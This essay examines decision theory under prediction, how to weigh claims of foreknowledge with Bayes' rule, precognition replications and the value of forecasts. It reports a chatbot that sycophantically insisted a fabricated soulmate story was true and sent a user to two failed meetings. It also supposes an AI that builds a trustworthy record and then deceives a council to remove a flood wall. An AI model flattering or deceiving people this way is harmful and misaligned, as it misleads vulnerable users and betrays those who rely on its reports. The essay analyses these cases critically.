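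Another philosopher, Reuben Stern, has proposed holding fixed everything the oracle tells you, even if your choice affects it. In Gallow's counterexample, an oracle tells you that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes, and you then choose between $1 and $100. If you hold the prediction fixed, you assume you will be $100 richer even if you take the $1, so Stern's rule lets you take the $1. That is a good reason to hold fixed only what your choice doesn't affect.

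### The marked present

On Christmas Eve, two presents from Santa are under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on one of them, but it won't affect who opens which. An oracle tells you that the present you mark will contain the toy. Should you mark your own?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends marking your own present, because doing so would be strong evidence that it contains something good. According to Gallow, someone following causal decision theory (CDT) should be indifferent, because Santa has already packed the presents and a sticker can't change what is inside them.

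Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a rule that keeps the causal calculation but changes its order. You first imagine marking your own present, which leaves the toy equally likely to be in either. Then you add the oracle's news that the marked present contains the toy, so it must be in yours. The same steps put the toy in your sister's present if you mark hers, so you should mark your own. In ordinary CDT, you add the news first. Either the toy is in your present and you will mark yours, or it is in your sister's and you will mark hers. In both cases, moving the sticker would leave the toy where it is.

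Huw Price also favours marking your own present, but his reason conflicts with Hitchcock's. Price keeps the ordinary rule and disputes the assumption that you can't affect what Santa did. He thinks causation depends partly on the perspective of the person deciding, and that by marking your present you cause Santa to have put the toy in it. If he is right, marking your own present is the correct choice under CDT.

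Gallow replies with a phrase from Lewis, who accused followers of EDT of "managing the news". You control what you will have reason to believe about the toy, which is easy to mistake for control over the toy. Suppose your sister is choosing instead, values the toy at $100, and has to pay $90 to mark her own present. If you could see into both presents, you would know that the $90 would be wasted wherever the toy was, because she would get it without paying if it was in hers and couldn't get it by paying if it was in yours.

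This seems right to me as a reply to Hitchcock, since it holds no matter what is in the presents. Price could answer that it assumes your choice can't affect the past, which is the point in dispute. But if you count as causing every past event correlated with your choice, CDT becomes hard to tell apart from EDT. The disagreement matters only when you have to give something up to get good news. In the original case you don't, because the sticker is free and you lose nothing by marking your own present.

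### Newcomb's problem

In 1960, the physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle about a predictor that uses present evidence, not information from the future. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already examined you, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

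| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right with probability *R*, whichever choice people make. Under EDT, taking one box is worth *R* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000. At 90% accuracy, that is $900,000 against $101,000. One box is better whenever

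*R* > 0.5005,

so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. Under CDT, the probability that the opaque box is full, *p*, doesn't depend on what you do now. One box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,000 more, so you should take both however accurate the predictor is.

The philosopher Robert Nozick, who published the problem in 1969, reported that people divide almost evenly and that many on each side think the others are being silly. He also presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate. But EDT still favours one box at 60%, because the expected payoff is $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both.

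The argument for taking only one box is that most people who do so leave with a million dollars, while most who take both leave with a thousand, and you have no reason to think that you are an exception. On this view, if taking both boxes were the wiser choice, the people who do it should end up richer.

The case for taking both boxes is clearest if you imagine a friend who can see into the opaque one. Whether it is full or empty, your friend wants you to take both. You know this without being told, so it would be odd to do otherwise.

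Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, answers that you and your friend face different problems, because your choice is evidence about what is in the box only until you know what is in it. His answer is consistent, but it means ignoring advice that you know a better-informed person with your interests would give.

Ahmed's better reply adds a bet. The opaque box now holds $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, you have to bet on whether the predictor was right about you. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, under both theories you should bet at that stage that it was right. But whatever the prediction was, someone who takes one box and bets "right" would have done $50 better by taking both and betting "wrong", and someone who takes both and bets "right" would have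 done $50 better by taking one and betting "wrong". So the complaint that you were certain to do better with another choice can count against followers of either theory.

### Who gets rich, and why

Most discussions of Newcomb's problem leave the predictor's method unexplained. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) argues that this is why 57 years of debate haven't settled the problem, and describes how someone could build a predictor with today's technology.

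Neal begins with a simpler predictor that treats everyone alike. It finds out what most people in a town would do. If most would take one box, it fills the opaque box for everybody, and otherwise it fills it for nobody. You know only that the share of one-boxers in your town is either 80% or 20%. If you consider yourself typical, there is an 80% chance that most people choose as you do, so EDT recommends taking one box. But everyone in the town finds the same thing in the opaque box, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

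Suppose there are two such towns of equal size, one where 80% take one box and one where 20% do. Across both towns, one-boxers receive an average of $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. The one-boxers are richer because most of them live in the town with full boxes, but nobody can move to that town by giving up the $1,000.

A predictor that makes individual forecasts could work in much the same way, with categories of people in place of towns. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts "one box" for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one. It is right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. Within each category, your choice doesn't change the chance that your box is full, so taking both gets you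 $1,000 more on average.

For this to be a real Newcomb problem, the predictor must be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take both, and you must not know anything about yourself that changes the probability that it is right, given your choice. The second condition is easy to break. Suppose a philosophy student knows that the prediction is based only on her subject, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can then work out that the opaque box is empty, so she should take both even according to EDT. Neal shows that the condition can hold if people don't know which category they are in, or know nothing that distinguishes one category from another. Getting the data would take money and deception, because the predictor's owner would first have to convince volunteers that it already worked.

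I find Neal's case for taking both boxes convincing for predictors of this kind, because we can trace the correlation between choices and full boxes to something other than the choices.

A nearly perfect predictor may be different. Neal argues that predicting almost everyone correctly, including people who keep changing their minds, would require simulating their thoughts in detail. If such a simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. Give each a probability of one half. If you are the person, taking one box loses $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is therefore

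½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

and both theories recommend it. This assumes that a simulated mind would be conscious and would care about what the real person gets. Nobody can currently simulate a person this well, and quantum physics may prevent an exact copy. An AI running on an ordinary computer would be much easier to copy, though Neal is careful to say that the right choice for an AI might not be the right choice for a person.

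There may be cases in between. A machine with a great deal of data about people might reach 99% accuracy without simulating anyone's thoughts. The argument from categories would still apply, so taking both boxes would be the right choice, but many more people would probably find that hard to accept.

### Are the two sides playing different games?

The physicists Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, think the problem has no single answer because it doesn't say which game you are playing. Let *y* be your choice and *g* the predictor's guess. There are two ways to write the probability of each combination:

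*P*(*y*, *g*) = *P*(*g* | *y*) *P*(*y*) or *P*(*y*, *g*) = *P*(*y* | *g*) *P*(*g*).

In Newcomb's problem, a player called Fearful assumes that the predictor sets its own accuracy, *P*(*g* | *y*), and that you set only *P*(*y*), where *g* is the predictor's guess and *y* is your choice. On that assumption, you should take one box. A player called Realist assumes that the predictor sets *P*(*g*) and that you choose independently of its guess, so you should take both.

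These assumptions conflict. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and you take one box half the time. You then take one box 90% of the time when it has guessed "one box", but only 10% of the time when it has guessed "both", so your choice isn't independent of the guess. With any fixed accuracy above 50%, it could be independent only if you were certain to take one box or certain to take both. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the paradox disappears once someone specifies which game it is. Newcomb, whom Benford knew, said he would take one box.

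The mathematics is right, but people who take both boxes don't need Realist's assumption. Neal points out that the prediction can depend on the choice probabilistically but not causally. A two-boxer can accept that the predictor is 90% accurate, and that the choice is therefore strong evidence of what the box contains, and still deny that the choice changes the contents.

Wolpert and Benford also say their analysis stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, even if the predictor simply watches what you do. But if the predictor fills the box after watching you choose, your choice affects what goes into it, and CDT recommends taking one box. Neither game's way of writing the probabilities shows whether your choice can affect the money, which is what matters to a two-boxer.

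### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT gives the same advice whatever you expect to do, but its advice changes with your expectations in a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. You have to travel to either Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city he predicted you would choose. His predictions are extremely reliable, but he isn't watching you now and will stay where he is whatever you do.

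Treat the predictions as perfect, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. Gallow then gives the values under CDT as

*U*(Aleppo) = *P*(you go to Damascus) and *U*(Damascus) = *P*(you go to Aleppo).

If you are 80% sure that you will go to Aleppo, Death is probably there, so under causal decision theory Damascus is worth 0.8 and Aleppo only 0.2, which favors changing your plans. But as you become confident that you will go to Damascus, Aleppo starts to look better. The two are tied only at exactly 50%. Evidential decision theory avoids this instability but doesn't help you choose, because both trips are equally bad news.

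Gallow thinks it is a flaw that CDT stops permitting a choice as soon as you start to act on that choice. But CDT is right that whichever city you go to, going to the other would have saved your life. With the marked present, you could control what to believe about the toy but not where it was. Here, where you go determines whether you die, even though you can't avoid expecting to die.

Tossing a coin helps if Death can't foresee how it will land. With a fair coin, you then have a 50% chance of survival. A biased coin is worse, because if it sends you to Aleppo 70% of the time and Death knows this, he will wait in Aleppo and you will survive only 30% of the time.

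If Death can foresee the toss, the coin is useless, because he will go to whichever city it picks. Neal gives the example of choosing by whether the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. The result feels random until you do the sum, but a predictor that simulated your thoughts would do it too. It might also be able to simulate an ordinary coin and the room you toss it in. No forecaster could predict a quantum coin, but an oracle that receives information from the future could still know which city you chose without having to predict the toss.

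CDT has trouble recommending the coin toss even when the result can't be foreseen. Let *q* be your probability that Death is in Aleppo. Going to Damascus saves you with probability *q*, going to Aleppo with probability 1 − *q*, and tossing the coin with probability one half. Since either *q* or 1 − *q* must be at least one half, one of the trips always looks at least as good as the coin, and a follower of CDT wouldn't pay a dollar for it. A follower of EDT would pay a lot, because people who toss the coin survive half the time and people who simply choose almost always die. EDT gives the better advice here, which is a reason not to treat CDT as correct in every case just because it does well against predictors that use categories.

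In Newcomb's problem, Nozick ruled out randomising by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone who tries it. Neal considers this restriction unmotivated. It rarely matters, because the usual arguments on both sides favour a definite choice.

### Advice the theories share

A planner can use a forecast without settling these disputes. If you know about something your choice can't affect, such as the coin that will land tails, you should take it as given under both theories, provided that CDT includes Gallow's repair. Under both theories, you should also take both of Newcomb's boxes if they are transparent, because you can see whether the million is there.

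Under both, you should also avoid a mistake that you have been predicted to make. Suppose you can have $1 or $100, and an oracle says you will take the $1. Gallow argues that you should take the $100, since the prophecy changes neither what you want nor what each choice would get you. EDT gives the same answer as long as you leave some chance that the oracle is wrong. If you are completely certain that you won't take the $100, the probability of any result given that you take it is undefined, so EDT can't assign that choice a value.

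If the predictor hasn't examined you yet, your behaviour can still influence what it puts in the box. Suppose you can sign a contract to pay a $2,000 fine if you take both boxes, and the predictor will read it. Under both theories, you should sign, because signing causes the predictor to expect you to take one box. The theories disagree only about people who haven't committed themselves beforehand and who choose after the predictor has filled the box.

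In ordinary planning, more information usually removes the disagreement. A careless follower of EDT might notice that towns that put out sandbags flood more often, and decide against using them because doing so would be evidence of a flood. But a council that has read the river gauge already knows how high the river is, so putting out sandbags gives it no further evidence about the river.

Defenders of EDT use the same reasoning, known as the tickle defence, in an imagined case where a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Once you notice the desire, smoking gives you no further evidence that you have the lesion. Huttegger extends this to people who reflect on their own beliefs and desires as they deliberate, and finds that the theories then agree more often than philosophers had thought, but not always. By this reasoning, the council would check what might have caused both its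 plan and the flood before treating the plan as a sign of what is coming.

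## How to weigh a claim to know the future

Whether to skip the armour, or to take one box, depends on how reliable the predictor is. In a thought experiment, that reliability is given, but in real life people have to estimate it by comparing the claimant's past predictions with what happened.

### Twenty correct calls

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. In its odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence if the claim is true) / *P*(evidence if the claim is false).

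The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by 10, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if it seems impressive.

Suppose a stranger tells you that she receives news from the future, and you put the odds that this is true at one to a million. She then makes twenty predictions on fifty-fifty questions, such as whether a share price will rise or fall tomorrow, and gets them all right. Someone with news from the future would certainly get all twenty right, while a guesser would do so about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts. If luck were the only other explanation, the odds that her claim is true would now be about 1.05 to 1, or roughly even.

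Her correct predictions may have other explanations. She may be a good forecaster who gets 80% right on questions that look like coin tosses to you. She may have inside information. In April 2026, Fortune reported that federal prosecutors had charged a US Army soldier who made $400,000 on the prediction market Polymarket from bets tied to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. She may be able to cause the events she predicts. A June story on Fortune's *Kalshi* page is about a Spanish football club accused of betting $600,000 on its own relegation. Or she may have made thousands of predictions and shown you only the twenty that came true.

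Here is how this might look for a million people who all claim to know the future. The numbers of each kind are invented.

| What the claimant really has | Claimants | Chance of showing you twenty out of twenty | Perfect records |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from the future | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Nothing, and guesses | 997,799 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.95 |
| Skill (80% right) | 1,000 | 1.2% | 11.5 |
| Leaked information | 100 | 100% | 100 |
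| Power over the events | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| A record selected from many | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

About 1,200 people have a perfect record, and one of them has news from the future. The chance that her claim is true has risen from one in a million to about one in 1,200, which is still too low to justify believing her. Another twenty correct predictions would hardly help, because they would eliminate the remaining guessers and nearly all of the skilled forecasters but still leave about 1,200 others with perfect records. Going further requires a different test, in which leaks, influence and selection can't produce a success.

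Some of these people are still worth listening to. Anyone who is right 80% of the time when market odds are 50% is an extraordinary forecaster, but that record doesn't justify claims of certainty.

### Hume on prophets and witnesses

David Hume reached a similar conclusion in 1748 without the formula. He argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous, and wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* that this applies "without any variation, to prophecies".

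The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a Bayesian reading of this rule, though scholars dispute whether it is what Hume meant. If a real miracle would almost certainly have produced the testimony, the miracle probably happened only when its prior probability is greater than the probability of getting the same testimony without it. The stranger fails this test because the prior probability that she had information from the future was one in a million, while about 1,200 in a million claimants would show you the same record without such information.

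Enough independent witnesses will outweigh any improbability if they tell the truth more often than not, as the computing pioneer Charles Babbage argued in 1837. If each is ten times as likely to report an event when it happened as when it didn't, six of them multiply the odds that it happened by a million. It is therefore too strong to say that no testimony could ever be enough, as readers have often taken Hume to mean. Earman makes this case in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*.

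The weak point of Babbage's calculation is its assumption that witnesses are independent. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argued in 2015 that even witnesses who haven't colluded are never independent enough for it, though he conceded that their reports can still add up if each new one contributes enough evidence. The same problem arises when several AI systems agree about the future. Forecasts from the leading models can be highly correlated, so agreement among six of them can be closer to the report of one witness than to the reports of six independent witnesses.

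### Perfect records without foresight

The best-known example of a faked prediction record is the story of the Baltimore stockbroker. A broker writes to 1,024 people. Half the letters say a certain share will rise this week, and the other half say it will fall. The next week, the broker writes only to the 512 people who received the correct prediction, and again divides them in half. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row and doesn't know about the letters sent to the other 1,023.

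That person might rightly calculate that ten correct guesses have a probability of 1 in 1,024. But the scheme was certain to give somebody a perfect record, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The eleventh prediction has a 50% chance of being right.

The mathematician Ellenberg, in *Betting On Math*, found no evidence that anyone has run this fraud. The closest case was a 2008 television programme in which the magician Derren Brown sent different horse-racing tips to thousands of people until one was convinced that the system couldn't fail. Brown then explained the trick. A legal version is common in finance. Companies start many investment funds privately, close the ones that do badly, and advertise the past returns of the rest. Once the public can buy them, the surviving funds do about as well as the median fund.

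Selective reporting can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. Scientists often publish striking results and leave the rest unpublished. *How Not to Be Wrong*, the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's review of Ellenberg's book, compares this to the stockbroker's scheme. AI makes the scheme almost effortless, because a developer can run a thousand versions of a forecasting bot and talk only about the best one. The remedy is to ignore the results that made you notice a forecaster and count only the predictions made afterwards.

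Vague wording also makes predictions more likely to succeed by chance. If a prophecy such as "a change is coming at work" has a 90% chance of seeming true to anybody, ten successes multiply the odds that the predictor has foresight by only 2.9, compared with 1,024 for ten fifty-fifty calls. Ambiguous wording has the same effect, since a sentence with three possible meanings, each with an independent 50% chance of coming true, has an 87.5% chance of coming true in at least one sense.

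An excuse for failure should make both hits and misses weaker evidence. Suppose someone who claims to foresee coin tosses says that the gift fails when sceptics are in the room, which is half the time, and that the calls are then only guesses. The claim now predicts 75% correct calls. Each hit has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 2, and each miss has a ratio of 0.5 instead of refuting the claim outright. This is fair if the claimant mentions the sceptics beforehand. Someone who mentions them only after a miss is still counting each hit at the full ratio of 2 while ignoring the misses.

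The claim "I prevented it" is harder to assess because it is sometimes true. Suppose a machine warns that a factory will explode this week unless the owner replaces a cracked valve. The owner replaces it, and there is no explosion. Even if the machine invented the warning, the factory had perhaps a 99.9% chance of getting through the week, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a real warning is only about 1.001. The warning may have been sound, like an outbreak forecast that leads a government to order distancing, but the quiet week is almost no evidence of that. The owner would learn more by checking the old valve for the crack.

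### The $35 that became $1.94 million

Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

Vague wording and excuses can't explain a gain from $35 to $1.94 million, because each contract either pays or doesn't. Luck is harder to rule out. The gain amounts to nearly sixteen doublings in a row. In a fair market no betting strategy can raise the expected value of $35, so the chance of reaching $1.94 million is at most 35 divided by 1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000. But according to The Straits Times, millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. If a million people each gambled $35 as boldly as possible, about 18 at most could be expected to get that far by luck, and we would hear about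 them and not the others.

So the return alone doesn't prove skill, although most customers don't gamble that boldly. Preseen's results in public contests are better evidence, because its entries count whether they do well or badly. Its bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, and Astral Codex Ten reports that it also beat every human in a Metaculus tournament about finance. A small edge would also be enough to produce the return, since a trader who gains an average of 2% on the whole sum with each bet would multiply it by 55,000 in about 550 bets. An edge of that size fits the analysis of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, which allowed for a small advantage over the market but not a large one.

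Skill at finding badly priced contracts is therefore the most likely explanation. Astral Codex Ten rounded the gain up to 100,000-fold and asked whether the AI could do it again, turning $2 million into $200 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. No market could pay anyone $200 billion, but a trader who knew the outcomes wouldn't need easy money. They could profit from any contract whose price still reflected some doubt.

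### Experiments on precognition

In *Feeling the Future*, the Cornell psychologist Daryl Bem (2011) described nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that appeared to show people sensing future events. In the first, 100 students looked at two curtains on a screen and guessed which one had a picture behind it. The computer chose the side only after each guess. The students were right 53.1% of the time when the picture was erotic and 49.8% when it wasn't. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, and Bem calculated that chance alone would produce such a strong combined result about once in 75 billion attempts.

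Like the stranger's twenty calls, that figure is evidence only against luck, not against selective reporting or flexible analysis. The curtain experiment alone is also weaker evidence than it sounds. It had 828 hits in 1,560 erotic trials, 48 more than expected by chance. Even under the hypothesis that fits best, a true hit rate of exactly 53.1%, this result is only about 19 times as likely as it is under chance. That would raise prior odds of one to a million to about one to 50,000.

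Other psychologists soon tried to repeat the work. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, reported three failed attempts to reproduce an experiment in which practising words after a memory test seemed to improve the earlier score. The three attempts had 150 participants in all. Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues, in *Correcting the past*, ran seven experiments of the same type with 3,289 participants and found no effect. According to Live Science's *Controversial Psychic Ability Claim Doesn't Hold up in New Experiments*, Bem suggested that Ritchie's team, who were sceptics, might have unwittingly influenced their participants. However, Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016), in *Feeling the future*, combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a positive effect overall.

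The Transparent Psi Project was designed to settle this kind of argument. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) repeated the curtain experiment with a design that 29 experts had approved in advance. Fifteen of the experts, including Bem, favoured the psychic interpretation and fourteen opposed it. The software sent every guess straight to a public archive, outside auditors inspected the work, and the team wrote its conclusions for each possible result before collecting any data. These safeguards left very little room for selection and made it hard to argue afterwards that the test had been unfair.

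Participants guessed right 49.89% of the time. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues then ran three more studies online, with 26,483 people (*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, 2025).

| Experiment | Erotic trials | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bem, 100 participants | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| Kekecs and colleagues, 2,115 participants | 37,836 | 49.89% |
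| Walleczek and colleagues, study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

The four replications had a combined hit rate of 49.87%. At Bem's rate, they would have produced over 13,000 more hits. Kekecs and colleagues calculated that their own result was 72 times more likely if people were guessing at random than if they did better than chance. This figure is cautious because "better than chance" includes rates barely above 50%. If random guessing is compared with Bem's exact rate instead, the ratio is about 10³³.

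In the second of the online studies, people did slightly worse than chance, a statistically significant result (p = 0.013) that a believer could explain by saying the participants had foreseen the erotic pictures and avoided them. The effect disappeared in the third and largest study, and Walleczek and colleagues consider a false positive more plausible. They also describe some of the explanations parapsychologists give for failures, such as "experimenter psi", in which the experimenter's own psychic powers spoil the result. No result can support an explanation like this, because it is compatible with any result.

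This evidence shows that Bem's curtain result was very probably an artefact, and that people who know nothing about the future can produce a published record with odds of billions to one against luck. As Kekecs and colleagues point out, it does not prove that precognition is impossible.

### Micky Small's two appointments

*ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes the case of Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California who used ChatGPT to outline scripts. In the spring of 2025, the chatbot began telling her that it had been with her through many lifetimes. Small believes in past lives, but says she never asked for role play and at first thought the messages were crazy. She repeatedly asked whether it was real, and the chatbot always said it was. Soon she was talking to it for more than ten hours a day. It called itself Solara and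 said she was living in "spiral time", in which past, present and future happen at once. It also told her that in this life she would finally be with a soulmate she had known in 87 earlier ones.

The chatbot then told Small that her soulmate would be waiting on 27 April, just before sunset, on a bench overlooking the sea at the Carpinteria Bluffs nature preserve. It also described what the soulmate would be wearing. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) reports that Small was expecting a fellow writer called Aven. She went to look at the place beforehand and couldn't find a bench. The chatbot said it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile away.

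On the evening itself, Small waited by the lifeguard stand while the chatbot told her to be patient. Half an hour after sunset, she went back to her car. When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT dropped the Solara voice and apologised for leading her to believe that something would happen in real life. Moments later it resumed the Solara voice and told her that her soulmate hadn't been ready and that she had been brave to come.

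Small kept hoping. ChatGPT now promised that the soulmate would also be a creative partner who would help her break into Hollywood. It set a new meeting at a bookstore in Los Angeles on 24 May at 3:14 p.m., but nobody came. When she confronted it, ChatGPT replied, "I didn't just break your heart once. I led you there twice." This time she stopped believing the chatbot.

We can estimate how much each miss should have lowered her belief. Suppose a chatbot that knew the future would describe the meeting place correctly 90% of the time, and an invented description would be right half the time, since benches with a view of the sea are common. The missing bench then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 1/5. Suppose also that a soulmate the chatbot had foreseen would turn up 95% of the time, and an invented one never would. Each missed appointment has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/1, or 1/20.

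| Belief at the start | After the missing bench | After the beach | After the bookstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 64% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 95% | 50% | 5% |

Even someone who started out 99% sure that the chatbot could see past, present and future at once should have been undecided on the way home from the beach. The excuse that the soulmate wasn't ready on 27 April shouldn't have changed that, because a chatbot with this ability should have foreseen it.

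The successes in this story were not evidence either. Small told Bond that the more the chatbot emphasised something, the more it felt as though it might be true. But a chatbot is about as likely to repeat a made-up story and insist it is real as it is to do so with a true one. Each repetition therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and even hundreds of them barely change the odds that the claim is true.

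Small was using GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI criticised as too sycophantic and retired in February 2026. The company says its newer models are better at recognising signs of delusion and distress. Small now helps to moderate an online forum for people who have been through similar episodes, some of which have ended in hospital or in suicide. She now thinks the chatbot was "reflecting back to me what I wanted to hear" and adding to it. Repeating and building on what someone wants to hear is a fifth way to seem prophetic, and it doesn't require a good record of predictions.

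### Futures nobody can check

Small could test her chatbot by going to the beach, but you can't test much of what the agent with the timelines says, because you will live through at most one of the ten thousand timelines it says it has been through. Suppose it tells you that if you take a job in another city, the company will fail within a year and your marriage will suffer, and that if you stay, you will be happy. If you stay and are reasonably happy, you can check what it said about staying, but you will never see the life in which you moved.

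You can still check parts of the other timelines. Your decision probably won't affect whether the company fails, so you can wait a year and find out. But for the same reason, you can't learn from it what difference your choice makes. Only the claim about your marriage depends on your choice, and you have to take that claim on trust.

An agent's good record of predicting the results of the options you chose gives only limited support to its claims about the options you rejected. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing the logician John Venn, the same person's testimony can be reliable on one subject and not on another. An agent might be very good at predicting what will happen but poor at predicting what would have happened. It could also exaggerate the dangers of every option it wants you to avoid. If you follow its advice, nobody will discover the exaggeration, just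 as nobody discovers a lie about a treatment that no patient receives.

Astral Codex Ten is less worried about this. Prediction markets can't handle such questions properly, because there is no way to write a contract that pays according to what one action would cause. The blog argues that an AI isn't after your money, so you can ask it for its best answer to the causal question, even though nobody can strictly grade that answer later. This is reasonable for a forecasting product with no stake in your decision, but much less so for an agent that has plans of its own.

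### Tests that would work

In a good test, the claimant writes down and dates the predictions and hands them over before the event. If publishing them might influence the outcome, the claimant can seal them, for example by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. The code doesn't reveal the prediction, but once the claimant releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text is unchanged. This still allows the stockbroker's scheme, because a claimant could publish codes for 1,024 different predictions and later release only the one that came true. The claimant therefore has to enter every prediction in a single numbered list, and someone else has to open all of them.

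The choice of questions matters as much as sealing the predictions. Twenty correct predictions multiply the odds that the claim is true by about a million if good forecasters gave each event a 50% chance, but by only 2.8 if everyone considered each event 95% likely. The 50% questions also make ordinary skill a less likely explanation. To rule out both skill and leaks, the tester can generate a random number after the prediction, as Bem did, ideally from a quantum source, so that only real foreknowledge would help. An agent that only simulates the future should fail this test, and it would be more credible if it said so beforehand.

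Claims of certainty are the easiest to test. If an agent says it knows how everything will turn out, ten correct answers to fifty-fifty questions favour that claim over guessing by about 1,000 to 1, and a single wrong answer refutes it. If it claims only to get 60% of such questions right, reaching the same odds takes about 340 questions on average. Modest claims therefore need much longer track records. People who claim certainty seldom agree to a test, perhaps because it could refute them so quickly.

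Testing claims about what would have happened under another choice requires a different design, in which chance makes the decision. Suppose a company faces 200 similar small choices, such as which of two letters to send to a late-paying customer. The agent predicts the result of each option in every case, and then a coin toss decides. Since the agent doesn't know which option the coin will select, it can't confine its errors to the one that nobody tries. About 100 customers will receive each letter. If the agent predicts that one letter works 70% of the time and the other 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a real gap of 20 points should be detectable.

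Nobody will decide at random whether to fight a war, so predictions about such large decisions can't be tested with a randomized experiment. The closest substitute is a simulated world that the tester can save and replay. In a game such as Freeciv, the tester can ask the agent to predict what would happen under each of two policies, run the game forward many times with each, and compare both predictions with the results. Success in a game shows that an agent can reason about alternatives, but it doesn't show that the agent understands a real marriage or country.

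### When the claimant gains from being believed

Someone's claim to know the future is evidence that they do, but its strength depends on what they stand to gain by making it. Suppose everyone who knew the future would say so. If only one in a thousand other people would make the claim falsely, hearing it multiplies the odds that it is true by 1,000. If the claim brings money or influence and one in ten would make it falsely, hearing it multiplies the odds by only 10.

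Forecasting companies have an interest in being believed. A co-founder of Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest buyers now, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, and the Kalshi story is excellent advertising. That is a reason to ask for the complete list of bets, though the story may still be true, and selling forecasts makes sense for a company that has used up the easy bets. Willingness to be tested is also evidence. If 90% of honest claimants would accept a fair test and only 20% of dishonest ones would, a refusal divides the odds that a claimant is honest by eight.

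The hardest case is an AI that tells the truth until it has something to gain by lying. If it wanted a river town to give up its flood wall, it could first build a perfect record of predicting share prices and elections. An honest AI would have the same record, so the town council couldn't use the record to tell which kind it was dealing with. And once the council trusts the AI completely, the AI's predictions about the council will tend to come true because the council acts on them.

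The council can reduce the danger by limiting how much depends on the agent's word. When the agent says the wall is unnecessary, the council can ask for reasons an engineer can check, such as gauge readings from upstream, and also ask forecasters who don't care whether the wall is built. If the only support for the advice is the agent's claim to have seen the future, the council should build the wall.

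## What good forecasts would change in human planning

A forecaster that passes every test of reliability can still be useless to a planner, because a forecast helps only if it leads somebody to act differently. How much it helps depends on what they would have done without it.

### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a coastal town has an 8% chance of a flood this winter, and a flood would cost it $100 million. A temporary barrier would stop the flood completely, but it costs $10 million and takes a week to put up. Without a forecast, going without the barrier is cheaper, because the town loses $8 million on average instead of paying $10 million for certain.

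If a perfect forecaster could tell the town a month ahead whether the flood was coming, the town would build the barrier only when it was, which happens 8% of the time. Its average cost would fall from $8 million to $0.8 million. Economists call the $7.2 million difference the value of information, and it is the most the town should pay for the forecast.

Errors reduce the value. Suppose the forecaster just says "flood" or "no flood", and is right with probability *a* in either case. If a flood is coming, a correct warning costs the town $10 million and a missed one costs $100 million. If no flood is coming, a false alarm costs $10 million. A town that always follows the forecast pays an average, in millions, of

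0.08 × [10*a* + 100(1 − *a*)] + 0.92 × 10(1 − *a*) = 0.8*a* + 17.2(1 − *a*).

| How often the forecaster is right | Average cost of following the forecast | What the forecast is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.80 million | $7.20 million |
| 90% | $2.44 million | $5.56 million |
| 80% | $4.08 million | $3.92 million |
| 70% | $5.72 million | $2.28 million |
| 60% | $7.36 million | $0.64 million |
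| 50% | $9.00 million | Nothing |

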